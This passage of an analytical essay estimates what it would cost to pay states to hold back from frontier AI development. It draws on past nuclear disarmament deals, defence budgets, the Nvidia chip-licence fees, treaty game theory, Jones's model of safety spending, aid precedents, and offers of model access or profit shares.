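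North Korea's later refusals are clearer. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close Yongbyon but would not trade the whole programme for an end to sanctions. In 2022, South Korea offered large-scale economic aid in return for disarmament. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, replied that no one barters their destiny for "corn cake". The price of disarmament had risen partly because North Korea now had a working arsenal to give up.

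### Libya, 2003

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It handed over centrifuges, uranium and bomb designs that it had bought from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Nobody paid Libya for these, but the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

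A separate settlement gives some idea of what this was worth. In August 2003, Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million to the family of each of the 270 people killed in the Lockerbie bombing. It would pay $4 million when the United Nations lifted sanctions, another $4 million when the United States did, and the last $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya was ready to pay 270 × $6 million, or about $1.6 billion, for the two American steps alone.

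This is a minimum for the value of the offer, but the method requires a maximum. If Libya valued the relief at $1.6 billion, its price for the weapons programme was no higher than that. But the relief might have been worth $10 billion or more to an oil exporter, and its price could have been anywhere up to that amount.

Fear of invasion may have influenced Muammar Gaddafi more than the sanctions did, which further complicates the inference. The United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003, citing weapons of mass destruction. Libya also had little to give up, since many of its centrifuge parts were still in their crates.

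In 2011, NATO aircraft supported a revolt against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's earlier disarmament deal had been a way to prepare the country for invasion.

### Iran, 2015

Iran's nuclear deal involved the most money of the four. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,100 and its stockpile of enriched uranium by around 98%, and it accepted close inspection. Most of the limits were to last ten to fifteen years. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their nuclear-related sanctions, but nobody gave Iran a security guarantee.

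The US Treasury estimated that Iran would gain access to about $50 billion in frozen assets. Oil sales also recovered. An extra million barrels a day at $50 a barrel is about $18 billion a year, which over ten years has a present value of $141 billion. If Iran expected the sanctions relief to last, the offer was worth around $190 billion to it and cost the other governments' budgets almost nothing.

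Keeping its nuclear programme also cost Iran oil revenue, which the US Treasury put at more than $160 billion between 2012 and 2015. Three years of enrichment were probably worth less than that to the government, even though it kept the programme going. Much of the unsold oil stayed in the ground, where Iran could sell it later. Its leaders may have expected the sanctions to fail sooner, and ordinary Iranians bore most of the hardship. Holding out also won better terms, since earlier demands would have ended all enrichment in Iran.

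The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the agreed limits in 2019. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and it was refusing an American demand to stop all enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, UN sanctions returned in September, and the two countries began a larger campaign against Iran in February 2026. Iran evidently wanted more for ending enrichment than for limiting it, though its government may also have doubted that the United States would keep a new agreement after leaving the last one.

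| Bargain | Rough value of the offer to the state | What it gave up | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | $1.7 billion, debt relief and promises | 1,900 warheads | It couldn't use them |
| North Korea, 1994 | $2.3–5 billion and promises | One of two routes to a bomb | It cheated, and the payers delivered late |
| Libya, 2003 | At least $1.6 billion | An early programme | Fear of invasion |
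| Iran, 2015 | Up to $190 billion | Part of a programme, for 10–15 years | The payers had created the costs they removed |

None of these states gave up an arsenal that it had built and controlled. Their programmes were weak, incomplete or only partly for sale, and no great power has ever sold a strategic lead. The figures are therefore of little use for estimating what the United States would want in return for giving up its lead.

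What happened to states that accepted past bargains probably makes restraint more expensive now. Governments that remember Ukraine and Libya will heavily discount promises of security, and those that remember the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 will do the same with promises of trade. Payers would have to make up the difference with something they can hand over immediately.

### Military budgets and chip licences

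Military budgets offer a quick but rough way to estimate S. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience that if China overtook the United States in AI, nothing else would matter, including the $1.5 trillion defence budget, according to *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026). Taken literally, this makes the lead worth as much as the whole budget. A payment of $1.5 trillion every year forever has a present value of $30 trillion at a 5% discount rate.

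A more careful method is to estimate how much extra defence spending would make up for the lost position. If it were 10% more for five years, S would be $150 billion a year, or about $650 billion in present value. SIPRI estimates that China spent around $314 billion on its military in 2024, so the same percentage increase over five years would have a present value of $136 billion.

These sums are no more reliable than the 10%, which is invented. A budget shows what a country is willing to spend on all its security, including soldiers' pay and pensions, but doesn't measure the value of one technology. Basing the sums on budgets also assumes that money can buy a substitute for frontier AI. If frontier AI could find the weaknesses in every military network, more ships and aircraft might not help at all.

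The second proxy is a deal from August 2025, when the United States let Nvidia and AMD sell two AI chips to China, the H20 and the MI308, in return for 15% of the revenue. Both were weaker chips that the companies had designed to meet earlier export rules. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Washington had blocked the H20 only that April, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion.

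American companies paid the government's 15% fee on chip sales to China, which came to $1.5 billion for every $10 billion sold, so the fee is a poor measure of what the country received for giving up a piece of its strategic advantage. Unless the companies raised their prices, China paid nothing extra, and the United States as a whole gained only what the companies earned on the sales. If half of the $10 billion was profit, the national gain was $5 billion, and the fee only determined how much of it went to the Treasury.

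The government had other reasons to agree. China supplies about 90% of the world's rare earths and had stopped exporting them, which halted some factories in the United States and Europe. An analyst who spoke to Gordon thought the licences were part of the trade truce and the fee was an afterthought to raise revenue. Officials also argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would come to depend on them. These benefits could easily be worth more than the fee, so the 15% doesn't put a useful upper limit on S.

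Little money changed hands, either. Chinese officials warned companies against using Nvidia's chips for government-related work, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025. A 15% share of that is about $7.5 million. In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The higher fee is consistent with the government charging for lost advantage, but also with it simply wanting more money from a more valuable product.

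### How the price depends on who else holds back

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on hardware-enabled guarantees, analyses the decision to join an AI treaty as a simple two-player game. These guarantees are a proposed addition to AI chips that would let a country prove to others how it had used the chips, or would stop the chips from doing forbidden work. The game depends on three numbers: the chance that a state wins the AI race, the value of winning, and the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.

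An equal treaty that both sides keep is worth 1 to each of them. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The value of racing is then

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning.

A state prefers the treaty if racing is worth less than 1. For example, Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Racing is then worth 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times the chance of winning, so a state prefers the treaty if that chance is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 74%.

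A leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the treaty's value of 1. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17%, or if it received a concession worth 0.08. Joining may still make sense for such a leader at other plausible values, as Aarne and Petrie say, but it doesn't at the values in their example.

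The follower has a 20% chance of winning, so racing is worth only 0.27 to it and it gains 0.73 from the treaty. It could pay the leader 0.08 and still be far better off. If the United States is the leader, then in the model China compensates it for stopping, which is the reverse of how side payments are usually pictured.

| Leader's price for joining (treaty = 1) | Chance of catastrophe 5% | 10% | 20% |
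|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| 80% chance of winning | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 90% chance of winning | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The table assumes that both sides hold back. If the leader paused alone and its chance of winning fell from 80% to 40%, the value of its position would drop from 1.08 to 0.54. The price of its pause would equal that loss, 0.54, which is nearly seven times the price of a joint pause. A figure for a country's S is therefore meaningless without a list of who else has signed.

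The model uses abstract units, not dollars. If the treaty is worth $30 trillion to the United States, the figure from the defence budget, then a concession of 0.08 is worth $2.4 trillion and the price of pausing alone is $16 trillion. Both sums depend on this exchange rate, and no evidence supports it over another.

The result is very sensitive to the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. The value is close to 1 for states that mostly want to keep what they have, and could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for states that want as much territory and wealth as they can get. At 2, the leader's price rises to 0.44, and it joins without payment only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 37.5%. The 10% chance of catastrophe is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer for an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least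 5%.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the treaty look too attractive, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than have AI destroy them both. If defeat is worth 0.3, racing is worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the follower. The leader's price rises from 0.08 to 0.13, which the follower could still afford.

Inspection matters as well as payment. The same formula applies to a member state's decision whether to cheat. If the other side would discover a violation quickly, the cheating state's chance of winning stays near 50% and cheating is worth only 0.68. If it could build up a long secret lead first, its chance might be 80% or 90%, and even a state that had been happy to sign would be tempted to break the agreement. Quick detection doesn't help with a leader whose 80% chance comes from a lead that everyone can already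 see. That state would need a concession, or a greater fear of catastrophe, to join.

### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration opposes an AI slowdown, arguing that the United States cannot pause because China will not. "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," Bessent said in October 2026 (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He also warned that Chinese models could be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but without the safeguards. In June, he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump also sees AI as a contest between the two countries (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

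China's public response gives the administration's assumption some support. When American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry rejected the idea and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. But neither government has had to answer a concrete offer. A refusal to pause unilaterally is consistent with two different situations. Both countries might prefer a joint pause to a race, in which case they need a way to check on each other but no payment. Or the United States, like the leader with an 80% chance of winning, might prefer the race even to a joint pause, and would then want compensation.

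Bessent's remarks point towards the second situation. He said in May that Beijing was willing to discuss safeguards only because of the American lead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). On this view, the lead is also a source of bargaining power, and a pause that let China catch up would weaken the United States in every later negotiation. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. But a government has good reason to talk this way even if it would accept a moderate payment, since a seller who seems eager gets less. When executives called for regulation, Bessent answered that the companies should slow down themselves, which would be odd if the lead were priceless.

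Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten its trade to get a mutual deal.

The treaty model shows where they disagree with Aarne and Petrie, whose follower is glad to sign because it gets an equal treaty worth 1. Suppose instead that the treaty fixes the current ranking and is worth only 0.6 to China, and that China thinks it has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.675, so China refuses. A trade threat that lowered the value of racing by 0.1, to 0.575, would get China to sign. A payment of 0.075 would have the same effect, but the United States would have to spend the full amount, whereas it spends nothing on the threat if China gives in.

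Trade pressure works in both directions. China's halt to rare-earth exports helped it regain access to American chips in 2025, and it could do the same in response to a threat over AI. A threat would also work only if both governments believed that the United States could keep restricting trade with China for years. It might still secure an agreement where money could not. But a government that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat, so the payers would need better inspection than for a deal that China wanted.

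Another way to address Goldstein and Salib's point is to change the ranking. If the terms let the follower catch up during the pause, its S falls and the leader's rises by a similar amount. Equal terms would suit China, but the United States would want more compensation for them than for any others.

### Whether security has a price at all

Governments trade security for other things all the time. Every government limits what it spends on defence, and Ukraine and Iran both accepted limits on weapons that they might have used to protect themselves. Many people would still reject the idea of paying states for restraint. When the United States agreed to the chip fee, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to "putting a price on our security concerns", because it told allies and rivals that American principles were for sale. Kim Yo Jong made the same objection from the other side in her remark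 about corn cake. An offer of cash can insult a government and harden its position, and if a leader thinks the country's survival is at stake, no sum will be enough, because money is no use to a country that doesn't survive. The objection is right about some states and some kinds of restraint, which in the acceptance rule are the cases where S is larger than anything the payers could offer.

A range for S can help find them. The table shows what it would cost to make up for a five-year pause with extra defence spending, based on military budgets of $1.5 trillion for the United States and $314 billion for China. The percentages are guesses. The lowest is for a joint pause that barely changes the balance between the two countries, and the highest is for a state that pauses while its main rival carries on.

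| Extra defence spending needed for five years | S for the United States | S for China |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $130 billion | $27 billion |
| 10% | $650 billion | $136 billion |
| 50% | $3.2 trillion | $680 billion |

The highest figure in each column is 25 times the lowest, and most of that difference depends on what the rival does. A treaty binding both countries could therefore save more than any fund is likely to raise. For a state with no frontier developer and no rival close to having one, S could be near zero, so the state's price would be little more than its lost income. Even the lowest American figure, which excludes any payment for lost income, is about equal to five years of climate grants at the 2024 level.

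## What payers would gain, and what they could raise

The payers' willingness to pay, W, depends on how many of their own people restraint would protect and how much they would spend to protect them. Governments already put a monetary value on preventing deaths when they write rules for roads and factories, and American agencies use about $10 million per death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

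*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $86,000, but avoiding the risk protects all the years a person has left, around 40 for the average American, and people could pay gradually. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

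### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much the United States should spend each year on making AI safer. In the main version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk. One year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on:

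risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent).

Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The country should keep spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. By the time the danger arrives, that value falls to about 120 times, because people will have fewer years left and later benefits count for less.

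In Jones's model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives figures from 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

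One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones called $100 billion a year easy to justify.

The annual percentages look too high, though. In the main version, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 a person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because spending is a share of ten years' income, but the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption.

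Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% would then be the best amount for a 10% risk, and 8.3% for a 5% risk. At 1% the best amount would be zero, and spending nothing would be best in many more of the simulations. The 2023 survey that Aarne and Petrie drew on, which Jones also cites, gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, spending well over 1% of GDP a year is still worthwhile.

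The figure of $100,000 a person does not depend on this part of the model. It is also the more useful one for side payments, because a payer who knows how much risk an agreement removes can multiply that amount by the figure.

### When the money buys restraint

A government can spend any amount on safety research, with each extra dollar buying a little less safety. But a payment for restraint works only if it reaches the payee's reservation price. If a state will accept no less than $100 billion, an offer of $90 billion buys nothing, and $110 billion buys no more than $100 billion would.

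Paying one state also removes only part of the danger. The payers have to multiply the total risk by the chance that this payee would have caused the catastrophe, and again by the chance that it keeps its promise:

W = value of a life × people protected × total risk × payee's share of the risk × chance of compliance.

Suppose the United States is the only payer, the total risk is 1%, the payee accounts for a tenth of it, and there is a 60% chance that the payee complies. The payment then removes 0.06 percentage points of risk, which is worth $6,000 to each American and $2 trillion to the country.

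| US willingness to pay, if the total risk is 1% | 30% chance of compliance | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee accounts for 1% of the risk | $0.1 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 10% of the risk | $1.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 40% of the risk | $4.1 trillion | $8.2 trillion | $12.2 trillion |

The payee's share should include only catastrophes that nobody else would have caused instead. If a rival would build the same dangerous system six months later, stopping the payee removes very little risk, however reckless the payee is. Its share is zero if it never intended to build frontier AI. States know their own plans better than the payers do, and those with no plans to build frontier AI have the most reason to offer to hold back in exchange for payment. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* studies this problem using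 examples from the Montreal Protocol.

A pause may postpone risk instead of removing it. If half the danger returned when development resumed, the $2 trillion would fall to $1 trillion. Payers are partly paying for whatever safety researchers achieve during the pause, so a payment for restraint is worth more if someone also funds that research.

The chance of compliance may be the hardest number to estimate. Ethan Kapstein's article *Side Payments in World Politics* argues that side payments work only if they are credible, which requires binding agreements. But no mechanism really forces either side to do what it agreed, as Princeton SPIA's summary of the article points out. Payers could hold back part of the money, as the ozone fund did, but any model the payee had trained before inspectors detected the violation would still exist.

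### What the payee gains

The payee's citizens would die in a catastrophe too, so the same method gives an estimate of R, the payee's own benefit from lower risk. For the United States, each tenth of a percentage point reduction in risk is worth $3.4 trillion. By the earlier delay arithmetic, a two-year joint pause would cost the United States about $2.8 trillion if it caught up over the following ten years. If the pause lowered the risk by a tenth of a point, R would exceed this cost by about $600 billion, which could be set against the loss of strategic position.

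If these values are right, the United States might agree to a joint pause without being paid. It hasn't, which suggests that its government thinks the danger is smaller, doubts that a pause would reduce it, or expects more from AI than these calculations include. Another possible reason is that nobody decides for all the laboratories together. Gilson reports that Jones sees the race between them as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that slowing down alone would change little.

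A payee might also knowingly accept a large risk in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a risk would be worth accepting if AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year forever but had a one-time chance of killing everyone. The answer depends mainly on *risk aversion*, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

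| Risk aversion | Highest risk worth accepting for 10% growth | If AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 1, every tenfold increase in consumption improves life by the same amount, so there is always more to gain. With risk aversion of 2, the improvement has a limit, and if a year of life is worth 6 units today, even infinite consumption can raise it only to 7. Risking everyone's life for an improvement of at most one-sixth is attractive only if the risk is small. With risk aversion of 3, the limit is 6.5. Jones's slides summarise the results for 2 and 3 as "2% or less", but the model gives that result only at 3.

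The last column affects the payee's price because a government that expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease will want more for holding back. About three million Americans die each year. If AI could halve that number, a two-year delay would mean roughly three million deaths that AI would have prevented, or 0.9% of the population. This would offset a reduction in catastrophe risk of almost one percentage point, though many of those people would be old and have fewer years to lose. The earlier estimates of L leave these deaths out because they count only lost income. Delay would cause far fewer deaths if existing models could find most of the cures, or if new treatments took decades to reach patients.

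Jones's table describes a choice between using AI forever and never using it. Houlden (2024) extends the model to a six-month pause, after which AI raises growth to 30% a year. Without the pause, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Safety research during the pause lowers this to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of Houlden's cases, the pause makes people worse off because it delays the benefits of AI. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. A payee that expects little from six months of safety research may therefore have an R close to zero even if it thinks AI is dangerous.

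### How firm the premises are

W rises in proportion to the total risk. In the worked example, a payer who puts the risk at 0.1% would pay $200 billion, while one who puts it at 10% would pay $20 trillion. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the disagreement. Many researchers in the survey Jones cites take the danger seriously, but researchers who build AI systems have no special skill in forecasting extinction.

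A large payment makes most sense when the payers are considerably more worried about the risk than the payee is, provided they trust the payee's promise to hold back. If both think the risk is high, the payee's R may be large enough for it to join without payment. If both think the risk is low, nobody will fund the payments.

The value placed on a life also varies between countries. The usual shortcut is to scale it with income. China's GDP per head is around $14,000, about a sixth of America's, which gives $1.6 million a life. China has 1.4 billion people, so avoiding a tenth of a percentage point of risk would be worth about $2.2 trillion to it, not far below the value to the United States.

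Jones's earlier model suggests that the value falls faster than income. With risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American would pay only about a fifth as much for an extra year of life. Poorer people get more from each extra dollar of consumption, so they are more willing to gamble for growth. At a seventh of American consumption, the formula gives a year of life no value, which is absurd. Jones notes that people should be willing to give up at least all their consumption to stay alive.

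These values measure what people can afford, not whose life matters more, but they affect bargaining. A poor country may reasonably want more growth and accept more danger than a rich one, which gives the rich one a reason to pay. The ozone fund relied on a similar difference in income. That difference is less helpful for frontier AI because the leading country is also one of the richest.

The sums so far count only people alive today. When Jones adds one future generation the same size as the present one, the value of avoiding extinction triples, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average American. In the worked example, W would rise from $2 trillion to $6 trillion. Counting every future generation equally could raise it almost without limit. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this argument,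 since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on catastrophic risk than governments do.

### What states have raised before

Rich countries' total development aid is a more practical guide to what payers could raise. It came to $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of the donors' combined income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). This total covers every purpose, from vaccines to housing refugees in the donor countries, and was 23.1% less than in 2024, the largest fall on record.

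The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects about $152 billion in official development assistance in 2026 and further cuts by 2028, partly because of tight budgets and pressure to spend more on defence. An AI fund that competed with vaccines for aid money would start at a disadvantage.

Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid in 2025, more than any other country has received in a single year. About $20.4 billion came from the European Union as loans under a scheme set up by the G7, a group of rich democracies. The OECD values the gift portion of those loans at only $2.4 billion. If the loans are counted at that value, donors gave about $27 billion, even though they saw the war as a direct threat to their own security.

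The Marshall Plan was much larger relative to the payer's economy. From 1948, the United States gave 16 European countries about $13.3 billion, worth $143 billion in 2017 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*. The German Marshall Fund's *The Spirit of the Marshall Plan* puts the cost at 5.2% of US GDP, and the George C. Marshall Foundation (2026) puts it at about 5%. Both figures are the plan's total cost as a share of a single year's GDP. Spread over three and a half to four years, the cost was 1.3% to 1.5% of GDP a year.

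The $2 trillion in the worked example is similar in scale, so a country has paid about this much before for a cause it considered urgent. Spread evenly over five years, the United States would pay about $400 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP.

President Truman's government had to work hard to get the money for the Marshall Plan through Congress. The European countries had asked for $19 billion. Some members of Congress called the plan "money down a rat hole", and Congress kept control by approving the money one year at a time. The government sent officials across the country to make the case, and by December 1947 only 17% of those who had heard of the plan opposed it. Its main attraction was that it would help keep communists out of power in western Europe. A fund that paid China to hold back would instead send money to America's chief rival. If Congress approved that money one year at a time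 too, a five-year promise would be hard to believe.

Jones uses Covid, the other precedent, to show that large sums are realistic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. If this spared each person a 0.3% risk of dying, Americans gave up about $1.1 million for each life saved, or a ninth of the official value of $10 million. Part of the gap arises because the disease mostly killed older people. Even so, the gap suggests that people in a real emergency may pay less than the official value implies.

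The 4% was lost economic activity, so it never passed through a government budget. Congress separately approved more than $4 trillion in relief, but nearly all of it went to Americans. Both precedents show what a country will bear to protect itself at home, but neither involved paying another state.

| Precedent | Share of income a year | Same share of US GDP in 2026 | Same share of all aid donors' income |
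|---|---|---|---|
| Development aid, 2025 | 0.26% | $82 billion | $174 billion |
| Marshall Plan | 1.3–1.5% | $410–470 billion | $870 billion–$1 trillion |
| Lost activity during Covid | 4% | $1.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

The last column includes the United States, which has nearly half of the donors' income. If it were paid rather than paying, the other donors could raise only a little more than half as much at the same rates.

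### Why each payer would rather others paid

If a payee holds back from frontier AI, every country is safer, including those that paid nothing. Suppose ten countries each value a payee's restraint at $40 billion, and that restraint costs $100 billion to buy. Together they would be willing to pay up to $400 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10 billion and has a net gain of $30 billion.

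But a country that drops out gets the full $40 billion benefit without paying, as long as the other nine go ahead. They would, since $11 billion each is still well below $40 billion. More countries can drop out for the same reason until only three are left, each paying $33 billion. If one of those three left, the deal would collapse, because the other two would have to pay $50 billion each, more than the restraint is worth to them. Three payers and seven free riders is therefore a stable result, but it is hard to reach because every country will wait in the hope of being one of the seven.

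Barrett (1999) compares many environmental problems to the prisoner's dilemma, because countries that each pursue their own interest all end up worse off. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993) that, among similar countries, agreements that no member wants to leave tend to be small. Members can pay other countries to join, but a member that pays then has a reason to leave and let the rest pay. In their model, payments enlarge the agreement only if some countries commit to staying.

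Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) offers a more hopeful model. When countries differ greatly, those with the most to gain can pay many of the others to take part. Frontier AI fits this model better in one respect, since a few countries could develop it and many others would share the danger. But the payers would still have to agree on who contributes, and most of the potential contributors are in similar positions.

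A very large payer could avoid the free-riding problem by acting alone. In the worked example, restraint is worth $2 trillion to the United States, so it would gain by paying $100 billion even if no other country contributed. Free-riding is a bigger problem when the price is higher than any single country would pay, or when the largest country refuses on principle to pay for everyone else.

Countries hesitate partly because they want assurance that others will contribute, Barrett told Inside Climate News in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. A fund could provide that assurance by making every pledge conditional. If each of the ten countries promised $10 billion on condition that all the others did the same, a country that refused would lose its $30 billion gain. But it might doubt this threat, because it would know that the other nine would still be better off going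 ahead. A lower threshold, such as eight of the ten, would make the fund harder to block but could let two countries benefit without contributing.

Even a fund that starts with enough payers may not keep them. In 2025, the United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total fall in aid, and Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom also cut theirs.

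## Paying in access, chips or profit shares

Payers who can't raise enough cash may be able to offer something that costs them less than it is worth to the payee. Access to an AI model seems well suited to this, because most of a model's cost comes before anyone uses it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) note in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that training is one huge expense however many people will use the model, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. Once a developer has paid for training, serving another country costs only the extra chips and electricity.

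### A worked example

Suppose a company sells access to its model for $240 a year and spends $50 a year serving each user. In the payee's country, 2 million people already subscribe. Another 8 million don't, because they each value access at only $100 a year. Giving these 8 million people free access would cost the payers $400 million a year and provide $800 million of value. A payee with a reservation price of $2 billion a year would then accept the access plus $1.2 billion in cash, so the payers would spend $1.6 billion a year instead of $2 billion.

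Extending the offer to existing subscribers would save nothing more. They would gain $480 million a year, but the company would lose the same amount in sales.

Many people can't afford an AI subscription. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, according to Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They also warn that sharing access may be redundant, because prices are falling and most people can already download good models for free. Free access would be of little use to the roughly one third of the world's population without a reliable internet connection.

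The example also depends on the company having chips to spare. If it has to turn away a paying customer for each free user, each free user costs $240 instead of $50. The payers would then spend $1.92 billion to deliver $800 million of value, and paying cash would be much cheaper.

Access is worth most to a country that can't buy it, such as China, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main models in January 2025. Finke assumes that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, closing that gap is worth 0.58% of GDP, or about $117 billion a year to a $20 trillion economy, for as long as the gap would otherwise last. That is nearly four times what rich countries gave in climate grants in 2024. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies would make full use of American models, but their government, which discouraged them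 from using Nvidia's chips, might not allow that. The United States would also be reluctant to supply its main rival.

### What treaty writers and researchers propose

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found three kinds of incentive: joint research projects, AI resources for states behind the frontier, and trade privileges. It gives no sums for any of them. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is equally vague, committing its members only to work in good faith towards distributing AI's benefits globally.

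Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could pay for cloud computing in poorer countries, or set up a shared pool of computing power, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN. Chips are more flexible than access to a finished model, because the recipient can use them to adapt models to local languages or build its own.

A joint project would give the payee a share in a model instead of a subscription to one. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose an international laboratory that shares its advances with every member. They argue that this would cost little, since giving the same information to another member is almost free. In a related plan by Miotti and Wasil, only this laboratory could train models using more than 10²⁴ operations, so each member would hold back at home while the joint project continued. Scholefield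 and colleagues reject exempting a joint project in this way. One limited to safety research would fit a complete halt better. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests letting the members of such a project own or cheaply license any commercially valuable discoveries.

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues instead proposes that mid-sized countries pool their money, researchers and chips to reach the frontier, because none can afford it alone. It projects that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, or about $1 billion each for twenty countries. Payers who want fewer frontier developers would not want to fund this plan. But it suggests that, in return for staying out, such countries might ask for cheap access to frontier AI that no foreign government can cut off.

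Profit shares come in two main versions. Under the Windfall Clause, which Dennis and colleagues describe, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits exceeded $1 trillion. Under an AI Growth Bond, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. This could start sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the total cost, because the public body would have to pay for the shares.

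The last source of money is a permit auction. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, proposes limiting the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy tradable permits, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer. The revenue would help poorer countries audit and evaluate AI systems.

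Christoph doesn't estimate the revenue. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. If permits added 50% to the cost of ten such runs, an auction would raise $33 billion, slightly more than a year of climate grants. But most of the buyers would be American and Chinese companies, so if the fund paid the United States, much of the money would go back to the country it came from.

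### The sums on offer to poorer countries

In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion (United Nations, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, 2025). In February 2026 he set the target at $3 billion (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Over four years, that would be $750 million a year, about five times the ozone fund's average.

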